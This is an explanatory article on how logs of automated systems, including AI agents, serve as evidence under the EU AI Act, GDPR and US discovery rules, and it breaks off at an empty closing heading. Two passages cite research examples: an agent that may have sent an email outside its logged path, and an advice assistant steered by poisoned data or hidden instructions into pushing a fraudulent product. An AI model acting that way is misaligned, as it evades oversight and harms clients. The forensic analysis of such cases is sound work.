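# Machine decision logs as evidence: what regulators and courts can do with them

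## What is a machine decision log, and what can it prove?

A machine decision log is a record that a machine automatically makes of its inputs, outputs, actions and state as it runs. Aircraft keep these logs in flight recorders, crash-protected units that store flight data and cockpit sound. Many cars have an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash. Trading firms log the orders their algorithms send, and banks, insurers and welfare offices log the output of software that scores or sorts people. A more recent kind is the log of an AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in a series of actions. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, "logs" means "the automatic recording of events" (European Commission, *Article 12*).

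Much of a log's value as evidence comes from the machine writing each entry before anyone knows there will be a dispute. Similarly, when US judges review a government agency's decision, they look at the grounds the agency gave when it acted and distrust reasons it supplies later (Brandes, 2026, *Record Sufficiency*). However, the party under suspicion has usually chosen what the machine records, and often holds the only copy.

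### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses software to decide on small loans, and an employee confirms each refusal. The bank, the applicant and the figures below are invented. One entry in the bank's log might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of decision | 11 May 2026, 10:42:17 |
| Applicant reference | A-308841 |
| Input values | Net monthly income €2,450; monthly debt payments €610; loan requested €12,000; months in current job 7; missed payments in past two years 1 |
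| Model version | credit-4.2.1 |
| Score | 583 |
| Threshold | 600 |
| Outcome | Refused |
| Confirmed by | Employee E-207, 10:42:26 |

Real logs vary a good deal. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) counts more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions. It proposes a single record, much like this one, of the inputs, the logic applied, the confidence, the authorisation and the time.

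Four other things sit close to the log, and people often confuse them with it.

Technical documentation describes the system in general. The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires a high-risk AI system (one in a category for which the Act sets extra duties) to have this documentation before it goes on the market, and the documentation must show that the system complies. *Annex IV* lists the training data, the accuracy for particular groups of people, and signed test reports among the contents. All of this can exist before the bank has any customers, and none of it mentions applicant A-308841.

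The decision rule is the calculation that turned five input values into 583, and the cut-off at 600. In an old-fashioned scorecard it is a page of arithmetic, and in a machine-learning model it is a large file of learned numbers. The log contains only the rule's version label, "credit-4.2.1". If the bank has since deleted that version, nobody can rerun the application through it.

An audit report gives an auditor's judgement of the system after examining it. The log may be one of its sources, but the report depends on which entries the auditor sampled and what the auditor was looking for.

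An explanation of the decision is a statement that the bank writes afterwards for the person affected, and the bank has an interest in how the refusal sounds. The Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A reader can only partly check the explanation against the log. If the bank attributes the refusal to the missed payment, the log entry confirms that the model received a record of one missed payment, but not how much it affected the decision.

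### What the entry establishes

If the entry is genuine and the software recorded its own steps correctly, the entry proves that version 4.2.1 received these five values on 11 May at 10:42:17, computed 583, compared it with 600 and returned a refusal. The bank can then no longer claim that a person assessed the case from scratch, or that a later and better version handled it.

The log proves what data the model received, which may not be true of the applicant. Perhaps the applicant's income was €3,450 and someone mistyped it. An investigator needs a payslip to find that out.

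The last line of the table shows only that someone using the account E-207 pressed a button nine seconds after the software had finished. It suggests, but does not prove, that an employee reviewed the refusal. Nine seconds is little time to read a file, so the entry might even help the applicant, but the person could have studied the application earlier that morning. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) makes the same point about approvals of an agent's emails. A logged confirmation records an event in an interface under a user's account, but not what the person understood. The table entry also does not show whether the person using E-207 had the authority to overrule the software.

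This entry cannot settle whether the rule discriminates. An input field for nationality would be a warning sign, but a rule can disadvantage a group without any such field. Months in the current job, for instance, may be lower for women who have recently returned from maternity leave. To detect that kind of disadvantage, someone has to compare outcomes across many applicants or feed the model test applications that differ in one respect. Even the bank's whole log may not be enough, because banks often do not record the traits that the comparison needs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) also treats non-discrimination as a property of a distribution of behaviour, which no finding about particular events can establish.

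A record of the refusal can be accurate even if the refusal was wrong. Brandes separates the truth of a record from the merits of the decision, and observes that an accurate record of a wrong decision lets a reviewer find the error.

### Integrity, completeness and answerability

The assumption that the entry is genuine needs testing, and so does the log around it. Three tests do most of the work.

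A record has integrity if nobody has altered, cut short or reordered it since the machine wrote it. If the bank changed the threshold in the entry from 560 to 600 after the applicant complained, the record no longer has integrity. Engineers guard against this with hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. If the data change, the hash changes too. In a hash chain, each entry also includes the hash of the previous entry.

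A log is complete if it records everything it should, but an incomplete log can still pass the usual integrity checks. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the example of an AI agent that pays a $450 refund after the software that checks its actions approves the payment. A moment later the database crashes and loses the last few seconds of data, including the record of the refund. The hash chain is one entry shorter, but it still verifies because every remaining link is intact. Shaw then caused such losses deliberately, using a database set to confirm entries before they reached the disk. Crashes destroyed seven decision records over five runs, and every damaged log passed verification.

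The same experiments also showed an opposite problem. Shaw's main design writes each decision to the log before it answers the agent. Across 155,946 requests, with deliberate crashes and network failures, every answer had a log entry, but the log also held 287 decisions on requests that never got an answer. An entry that reads "allowed" therefore does not establish that the action took place. These figures come from one product on one laptop, so the rates mean little for other systems, but such errors can happen there too.

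An outsider generally finds a missing entry by comparing the log with a record that somebody else keeps. If the bank's website counted 1,204 applications on 11 May and the log holds 1,198 decisions, the difference of six needs explaining. Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway, run by a different team, recorded four from the agent's account. The comparison doesn't show whether the agent sent the extra email outside its logged path, the log dropped the entry, or a person used the account.

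A log has answerability for a factual question if it contains enough information to settle that question, so the same log may answer one question and be useless for another. Janssen, who turns the idea into a formal criterion, takes a log of only actions, times and permissions and asks whether protected data left a controlled environment. The log shows that the agent sent something, but not what class of data it sent or whether the recipient was outside the environment, and more entries of the same kind would not help. Janssen argues this by construction. A planned trial with expert panels had no published results as of July 2026, but it is hard to see how the argument could fail for the examples given.

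A log can pass all three tests and still be false if the machine recorded something untrue, for example because its clock ran an hour slow or a bug stored the wrong score. Brandes notes that any procedure that examines only the record gives the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form. Detecting the false one therefore requires evidence from outside the record.

### The legal terms

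A log has to prove different things depending on who is using it and in what kind of proceeding. In regulatory enforcement, a public authority checks whether a firm has followed the rules, and it can order changes or impose a fine, often without showing that anyone lost money. In a civil case, a person or firm sues another, usually for compensation. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and seeks punishment. A bank's log of loan decisions could be used in all three. A regulator might check whether the bank reviews its refusals as the law requires, an applicant might sue for discrimination, and a prosecutor might charge a manager with falsifying entries.

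The standard of proof is how certain the decision-maker must be. A civil claimant normally needs a "preponderance of the evidence", which LSU's *Standard of Proof* page describes as a majority, or 51%. English and Australian lawyers call this the balance of probabilities. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. US law also has an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, which FindLaw's *standard of proof* entry assigns to certain civil actions such as fraud suits. The standard for regulators varies by country and statute. Logs often fail to settle a question, so the burden of proof also matters a great deal, because it determines who loses when that happens.

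Evidence is admissible if a court will consider it at all, and its weight is how much it counts once admitted. The threshold for relevance is low. Under US Rule 401, evidence needs only "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" (Counsel Stack, *Federal Rules of Evidence*). The nine-second confirmation would easily meet that test, but a judge might still give it little weight.

Before a court admits a log, the party offering it must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what that party says it is. The US test is modest, requiring evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that this is so (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017, *Authenticating Digital Evidence*). Since December 2017, US rules have also let parties authenticate records from an electronic process without outside evidence. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains this change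 as a way to avoid needless disputes.

Authenticating a log does not show that its content is accurate. A printout of the bank's log can be authentic even if the clock was wrong. US law blurs this distinction, because one of its listed ways to authenticate evidence is to show that a process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026) reports that the federal committee on evidence rules considers this an odd fit for authentication. The committee has drafted a separate reliability rule for AI output, which cannot take effect before December 2029. How much reliability matters also depends on what the evidence is meant to prove. The model's soundness is central if the bank offers the score of 583 to prove that the applicant was a poor risk. But if the applicant offers the same entry to prove that the bank relied on the score, it can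 serve that purpose even if the model is unsound.

Discovery, called disclosure in English law, is the court-supervised stage in which the parties must hand over relevant evidence. The loan applicant has a refusal letter but the bank has the log, so without discovery the applicant may have no case. Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. An example is the bank letting a routine deletion erase the log after learning of the lawsuit.

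### Four uses of a log

People use logs to find a cause, prove a breach of a rule, assign blame, or clear the party under suspicion. Each purpose requires something different from the same record.

An incomplete log is least of a problem when the aim is to find a cause, because an engineer can start from a fragment, form a guess and test it on the machine. But the log seldom contains the cause itself. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant at a financial advice firm that begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document store, a malicious instruction hidden in a text, a model update or a weak permission check. The firm can use its logs to trace what the assistant read and did, but only the company that built the model can examine its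 training data. A regulator who sees only the assistant's answers has to infer the cause from its behaviour, with less confidence.

A single log entry can prove a breach. If the rule is that an employee must confirm every refusal, one authentic entry showing a refusal and no confirmation may be enough, whatever the rest of the log contains. Zhao and colleagues add that when the breach consists of something missing, such as a confirmation, the record that should contain it must be complete for the period. Otherwise the bank may have confirmed the refusal and lost the record of it.

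Decision logs rarely record the facts needed to assign blame. Suppose the threshold of 600 was a mistake. The log shows that the software applied it, and may show which account was used to enter it. Whether the employee, the bank or the software's supplier is responsible depends on who owed a duty to whom, what each of them knew, and what their contracts say. Emails and witnesses usually matter more than the log on these questions.

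An incomplete log does the most harm when the accused party is trying to clear itself. To show that it confirmed every refusal in May, the bank has to account for all of them, including any that its log left out. Zhao and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that a party's own records can never be enough for this. Suppose an employee confirmed every refusal in the bank's log. The log would be identical whether or not the software also issued an unconfirmed refusal and failed to log it, so nobody who reads only the log can tell whether that happened. Signatures and hash chains do not help, because they protect only the entries that exist. The verdict should then be "undecidable", unless someone outside the bank's control kept a record in which the extra refusal would appear.

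Courts must decide a case even when the log leaves a question undecidable, and they do so by applying the burden of proof. A criminal defendant does not have to prove that every refusal was in order. An incomplete log may be enough to leave a reasonable doubt and win an acquittal, even though it would never satisfy an auditor.

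## What do laws on AI require to be recorded?

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record logs, and requires their providers and deployers to keep those logs, although neither duty applies yet. Article 12 covers what a system must be able to record, and Articles 19 and 26 cover how long the provider and the deployer must keep the logs. The Act's definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), describe the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system professionally. A bank that buys credit-scoring software is therefore a deployer, while a bank that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

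A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and biometric identification. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products under those laws is also high-risk. Article 12 does not directly apply to the part of Annex I that covers aircraft and cars, whose recorders follow older, separate rules.

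### What the system must be able to record

Article 12 governs how providers build high-risk systems. Its first paragraph, as given on the European Commission's page, requires that such a system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. Under a literal reading, a system with a working log function meets this requirement even if the firm using it has switched the function off. Providers can address this by stating in the instructions for use that logging must stay on, since deployers have to follow those instructions. The log function must work for the system's lifetime, but this requirement doesn't oblige anyone to keep the entries that long.

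The article requires the log's content to serve three purposes. The first is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. A substantial modification is roughly a change that the provider's original compliance assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The second purpose is post-market monitoring, the provider's continuing review of how the system performs in use. The third is the deployer's monitoring of the system's operation.

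All of these concern supervising a system rather than settling a dispute over a single decision, which affects what a provider may be able to leave out. In the invented loan refusal from the previous section, the log almost certainly needs the model version, because otherwise nobody could tell from it that the model had changed. Monitoring would be hard without times, scores and outcomes. It is less clear that the log needs the five input values. A provider might log each score but store the inputs only as daily averages, arguing that averages are enough to show whether the applicants are changing. An authority could reply that the risks in question include risks to fundamental rights, and that nobody can look for discrimination without the individual inputs. The authority seems to have the better argument, but no court has ruled on it. The case for recording which employee confirmed the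 refusal is weaker, because the Act expressly requires a similar field for only one kind of system.

That kind is remote biometric identification, which recognises people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. An example would be a set of station cameras that checks passengers against a police watchlist. For these systems Article 12(3) sets a minimum:

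- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

A passenger whom the police stopped by mistake could use these fields to show when the system was running, which watchlist it searched, which image produced the match and who approved it. The minimum doesn't include the similarity score, the threshold for a match or the software version, so the passenger couldn't use these fields to show that the police had set the threshold too low. It also leaves out the faces that produced no match, with good reason, because a record of every passer-by would itself be a surveillance database. But without at least a count of the faces scanned, nobody can calculate how often the system raises a false alarm.

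The reference to the database is ambiguous too. Watchlists change, and an entry that reads "wanted persons" proves little a year later unless someone also kept a copy of the list from that day. Police who search recorded footage must also document each use in the police file, which may fill some of these gaps, though officers, not the machine, write that file.

### What the text leaves open

For every other high-risk system, the Act does not list the fields a log must contain. It also does not prescribe a format, so a provider could keep the log in a form that only its own software can read.

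Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require logs to be tamper-evident, meaning built so that a later change leaves a trace. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's requirements down into checks that an assessor can carry out. One check is that the system's actions and decisions go into tamper-evident logs, but the source cited for it is an audit manual from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. The advice is sensible and an assessor may well insist on it, but a provider that stores its log in an ordinary editable file has not obviously broken Article 12. An authority might try to require tamper-evident logs under Article 15, which covers cybersecurity. However, that article is mainly about attacks on the system, while the usual worry in a dispute is that the log's owner has edited it.

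The vagueness about fields matters most for systems with several stages. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) found that the Act gives "limited operational guidance", so they worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a set of questions for providers. Their example is a hiring system that extracts the facts from CVs and job descriptions, converts them into numerical form, scores each candidate against the job and ranks a shortlist, from which a human recruiter chooses. Article 12 does not specify which of these steps count as events. If the system failed to extract a candidate's degree because of the CV's layout, a log of final scores would show only a low score, and finding the mistake would require a log of the extracted facts.

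In that example, another company's general-purpose model does the work at several stages. Punzi and colleagues point out that the provider of the hiring system is responsible for its compliance but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. Article 25(4) of the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access, and a 2026 amendment added a fine for failing to do so. Article 25(4) does not mention logs, so whether the supplier must keep a record of each request and hand it over depends on their contract.

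Later documents may settle some of this. Harmonised standards are detailed technical specifications, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. Buscemi and colleagues described the European work on these standards as still in progress in 2025, and delays in that work were one reason the high-risk rules were postponed. A separate international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the content of logs in more detail. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Article 12 and on deployers' duties.

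### Who has to keep the log

Article 19, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep the logs that their systems generate "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must do so for six months or more, depending on the system's purpose, unless other EU or national law sets a different period. Article 26(6), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, places nearly the same duty on deployers, with the same condition about control and the same minimum period.

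Together, these articles cover the simple cases. If an employer runs hiring software on its own computers, the employer has the log. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor has the log and the employer may have nothing. The condition about control causes trouble when a contract ends. The software vendor FluxPoint Studios warns in its guide to Article 12 that a system routinely outlasts a customer's subscription to it, so relying on the vendor's log is risky. The vendor must still keep the old entries for its own minimum period, but the former customer may have to request them from a company it no longer does business with.

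Even a deployer that holds its own logs may not be ready to produce them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for privacy professionals before the deadline moved, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that those policies cover the particular AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. This is a practitioner's impression, not a survey, but it fits the way firms buy software, one department at a time.

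Article 26(5) gives deployers a reason to look at the log before any dispute. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using it. After a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental-rights law, they must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The paragraph does not require deployers to read the log at fixed intervals, so how closely they must check it depends largely on the instructions.

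Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law already requires, and they fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with that law's internal governance rules. The retention period for the refused loan's logs therefore comes from the bank's sectoral rules, and may well be longer than six months. The six-month minimum matters more for employers, schools, landlords' software suppliers where the Act covers them, and public offices.

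### The fines

A company that fails to record or keep logs can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The higher tier that some papers quote, €35 million or 7%, applies only to the practices that Article 5 prohibits, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows. The fine for logging failures comes from Article 99(4), which covers breaches of Article 16. That article requires providers to build systems that meet the technical requirements, including Article 12, and to keep the logs under Article 19. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16* page reproduces both obligations. The logging duty for deployers is in Article 26 itself, which Article 99(4) also names.

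For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is therefore €60 million. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps", a new category for companies just above that size. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the category's limits as fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million, the amendment lowered the maximum fine for a logging failure from €15 million to €4.5 million.

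Two features of the penalty scheme weaken its protection of evidence. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a welfare office or police force that loses its logs might pay nothing. And a company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces a lower maximum fine, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The maximum for losing a log is therefore higher than the maximum for handing over a doctored copy, although the doctoring might also breach the duty to keep the log, and national criminal law may apply.

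### When the duties begin

The logging duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. According to its recitals, it did so because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were late. Lewis Silkin (2026) dates the regulation's entry into force to 27 July 2026, less than a week before the duties were due to apply. The amendment did not reword Articles 12, 19 or 26.

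No authority has yet enforced the logging duties in Article 12, and no court has decided what "events relevant for" monitoring means, so any account of how the article works in practice is a prediction.

The amendment also confirms a broad exemption for older systems. The Act applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market at the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the recitals, a system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model had gone on sale by then. A vendor that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the tool to new customers in 2029 without adding a log, provided that the design stays the same. The exemption is only temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

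The effect of this exemption depends on how often systems change. Vendors that rebuild their products every few months will soon lose it, while an old scorecard could keep it for a decade. It isn't obvious whether retraining a model on newer data, without changing anything else, is a significant change in design. An authority that suspects such a change would want dated records of each version, but the law doesn't require them for exempt systems.

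Some products may end up under different rules. The amendment took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime and required the Commission to add matching requirements, including one that reflects Article 19, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 where existing product law gives equal or better protection.

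### Is six months long enough?

Keeping logs for six months may be enough for someone who complains quickly. Some employment claims have to begin within weeks or months of the decision, and a lawyer who writes promptly can warn the employer to preserve the log before its routine deletion. Six months of entries can also be enough for a statistical comparison. A system that handles 1,000 applications every working day produces around 125,000 entries in that time, which can reveal even fairly small differences between groups if the log or another source identifies the groups.

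Many claims start much later. In France, an employee has five years from the discovery of discrimination to claim damages for it. Germany's ordinary limitation period is three years, counted from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant learned of it. A rejected candidate seldom knows at first that software scored the application badly, and may ask the employer for reasons and then approach an equality body before seeing a lawyer. By then the employer may have lawfully deleted the only log entry about this candidate. Later entries might still show that the system treats a group unfairly, but only if the system has not changed since.

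The Act can allow a company to delete log entries years before the deadline for fining it over the events they record. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises certain systems, including those that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Under the European Union's amending regulation, it has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, and longer if the infringement continues. If six months was an appropriate retention period for such a system's log, the company could delete an entry from 1 March 2028 on 1 September 2028, while the AI Office could still bring a case over the same event until 1 March 2033. The Office can order a company to retain data, but this doesn't help if the company has already deleted it.

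Article 18 requires providers to keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator in the fourth year can therefore expect to find a full description of how the system should have behaved, but may find no record of what it did.

The duty could be read as requiring firms to keep logs for more than six months, because six months is only the minimum and the period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. An authority could argue that a hiring tool's log should be kept for as long as a rejected candidate can sue. But a company could answer that the tool's purpose is to select staff, which has nothing to do with time limits for lawsuits. Data protection law also limits retention, because firms should not keep personal data longer than they need it. A cautious firm may still keep the log for longer, since it would need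 the complete log to clear itself.

### Records and documents in other countries

Few other laws on AI require both that records be made and that they be kept. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, require employers to preserve data that went into or came out of an automated-decision system. Employers must keep it for four years from the creation of the record or from the personnel decision, whichever is later. The regulations do not require the software to have a logging function, so an employer whose system stores very little has little to preserve. This could still be the more useful rule for a claimant, because most hiring software stores its inputs and scores anyway and four years is long enough to cover many delays.

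China requires event records, but mostly of network activity rather than algorithmic decisions. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to log network operations and security incidents, and to keep those logs for at least six months. Such logs can show when a user connected to a service, but not why an algorithm gave that user a particular score. Under the country's 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content, a service that supplies such content without a visible label at a user's request must log the recipient and keep that log for at least six months.

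South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI to prepare and keep documents that show what they did to make the system safe and reliable. Colorado's AI Act, in the form that the legislature passed in 2024 and postponed in 2025, also required deployers to keep their impact assessments and supporting records for at least three years after they last used the system. A regulator can use documents like these to check whether a company thought about discrimination before it used a system. A person whom the system turned down would still need a different record to find out what happened to their application.

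## How do authorities and claimants obtain a log, and what happens if it is missing?

Regulators, litigants and the people a system has assessed each have a separate legal route to its log. US litigants have the broadest access, because a court can order the other side to hand over records in bulk. In Europe, people can usually get only the data about themselves, and an authority that obtains a whole log must keep it confidential. When a log is missing, its owner often suffers no penalty in court, unless they destroyed it on purpose or the law shifts the burden of proof.

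### Regulators

Article 21 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 21*, lets an authority demand that the provider of a high-risk system give it access to the system's automatic logs. The authority must make a "reasoned request", presumably one that explains why it wants the logs. Like the duty to keep logs, this power covers only logs under the provider's control. If a bank runs the software on its own servers, the provider can truthfully say it has no log.

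The authority can then turn to the bank, by a less direct route. A 2019 EU regulation on market surveillance, the official checking of products on sale, lets authorities require businesses to supply data and technical information about a product's compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the AI Act extends this regulation to AI systems and to every "operator", a term that includes deployers. For AI that a bank uses in its financial services, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor, which is used to inspecting bank records.

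Article 74 also gives authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to its training and test data. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have either exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. This restriction may matter little in a dispute over one decision. An inspector with the logged inputs for the refused loan and a working copy of version 4.2.1 could rerun the application and change one value at a time without reading any code.

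After a serious incident, it is the provider that must approach the authority. Under the European Commission's *Article 73* text, the provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first telling the authorities. Otherwise a provider could retrain a faulty model to see whether the fault disappeared and overwrite the old version, and nobody could then run the logged inputs through the model that failed.

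This protection is weak. The provider has to give notice of the change but does not need permission. The rule also covers only an "investigation" that alters the system, so a provider that installed its ordinary weekly update the day after an accident could argue that it was not investigating. Article 73 does not mention logs. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes early warning and accountability among the aims of the reporting duty, which may explain why the article has so little on preserving evidence.

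Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights have to go through the market surveillance authority. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets them request information and documentation that companies create or maintain under the Act, in machine-readable form. That authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The amended article does not name logs either, but they should qualify because the Act requires companies to keep them. An equality body could then compare months of loan decisions across groups, which no single applicant could do.

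Under the same amendment, the AI Office can charge a company it supervises up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day that the company fails to answer a formal information request or submit to an inspection. For a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is roughly €274,000 a day.

For now, authorities can use these powers on few high-risk systems. The amendment postponed the logging duties, Article 21 and the rules that classify systems as high-risk. It did not postpone Article 74, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*.

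None of this gives a claimant the log. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page says anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, but under Articles 21 and 74, what the authority obtains is subject to confidentiality rules. However, the AI Office must publish its infringement decisions, including the company's name, and a claimant might learn from one of them what to ask a court for.

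### People asking for their own data

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, anyone can already ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, normally for free. The organisation has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. The person does not have to give a reason. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice upheld this right for a patient who wanted dental records in order to sue the dentist.

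Two rulings show how much of a log this right covers. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), decided in June 2023, a customer and former employee of a Finnish bank asked who had looked at his customer data in late 2013 and why. The bank said it had been checking a possible conflict of interest but would not name the staff involved. The Court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations, but to the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively. Even then, the bank had to take the employees' own rights into account. The case concerned people opening a file, but the reasoning should also apply to an automatic record of when a model processed someone's data.

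*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, dealt with the calculation itself. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer failed an automated credit assessment. The customer wanted to know what Article 15's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions covered. The Court required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

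The word "actually" matters for logs because a company needs the inputs and the model version from the time to explain what a model did with one person's data two years ago. A general description of how its scoring works would not be enough.

Applied to the invented loan refusal, the two rulings suggest the following:

| Log entry | Could the applicant get it under Article 15? |
|---|---|
| Time of decision | Yes, on the reasoning in *Pankki S* |
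| Input values, score and outcome | Yes, because they are data about the applicant |
| Threshold | Probably, at least indirectly, since the bank must explain how the refusal came about |
| Model version | Doubtful, because the label describes the software |
| Identity of E-207 | Only if the applicant needs it to exercise a right, and after weighing the employee's interests |

The applicant may not have a right to the logic, because that right is certain only for decisions that software takes alone, and an employee confirmed this refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, however, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The employee's nine-second confirmation, recorded in the log, would help the applicant argue that the bank drew strongly on the score.

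Companies often respond to such requests by claiming trade secrecy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court accepted that secrecy can limit access, but it required the company to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. This approach seems sensible, but it depends on an authority having the time and expertise to assess a scoring model, even in a dispute over a €10 phone contract.

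More importantly, Article 15 gives people access only to their own data. An applicant who suspects discrimination also needs other people's results, and would have to persuade many of them to make requests and share the replies. Uber and Ola drivers tried something similar in the Dutch courts, with mixed success.

### Litigants in the United States

In US federal courts, a party can demand any information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, unless a privilege such as lawyer-client confidentiality protects it. This includes records that a supplier holds, if the opposing party has the legal right to obtain them. A claimant can also subpoena the supplier directly. Trade secrets rarely justify a complete refusal. Judges usually issue a protective order instead, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it.

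During discovery, a court can order a company to suspend its routine deletion of logs, as happened in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The New York Times and other publishers accuse the company of copying their articles to train ChatGPT and of reproducing them in its answers. ChatGPT's logs contain users' prompts and the system's outputs, so they can show how often it reproduced an article. When a user deleted a chat, OpenAI normally erased it within 30 days. The publishers objected that this destroyed evidence, and on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order did not cover OpenAI's enterprise customers or those business users who had a zero-retention agreement.

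District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October the court ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats, effective 26 September, except for chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved.

The parties then argued over how much the publishers could read. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to run its own search of the sample and hand over only the matching conversations. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, after removing details that identified the users. On 2 December Wang declined to reconsider, and Stein affirmed the decision on 5 January 2026.

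The publishers wanted the conversations partly to look for copied text and partly to answer OpenAI's accusation that they had manipulated ChatGPT into producing their examples. Wang considered conversations relevant even if they contained no copied text. OpenAI relies on fair use, a defence that depends in part on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Ordinary conversations are evidence of what people use ChatGPT for. The rulings concern who may examine the logs and do not decide what the logs prove.

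OpenAI objected mainly on privacy grounds, arguing that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Even on that figure, about 2,000 of the 20 million would be relevant, which is a substantial body of evidence. A large sample also allows a fairly precise estimate of how often something rare happens. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one in every 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples, give or take 30.

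The judges accepted that users had a privacy interest, but found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI would remove identifying details and produce only a small fraction of its tens of billions of logs, and a protective order would restrict access. Stein also rejected a comparison with secretly recorded phone calls, because ChatGPT users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

Removing identifying details is probably the weakest of these safeguards. Software can delete names and phone numbers, but a user who mentions a rare illness, an employer and a small town may still be recognisable. The protective order gives users more protection because it binds the lawyers and experts who read the files. The preservation order is harder to defend on privacy grounds. It affected everyone who deleted an ordinary chat during those months, and Wang refused to let individual users join the case to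 object.

### When the owner deleted the log

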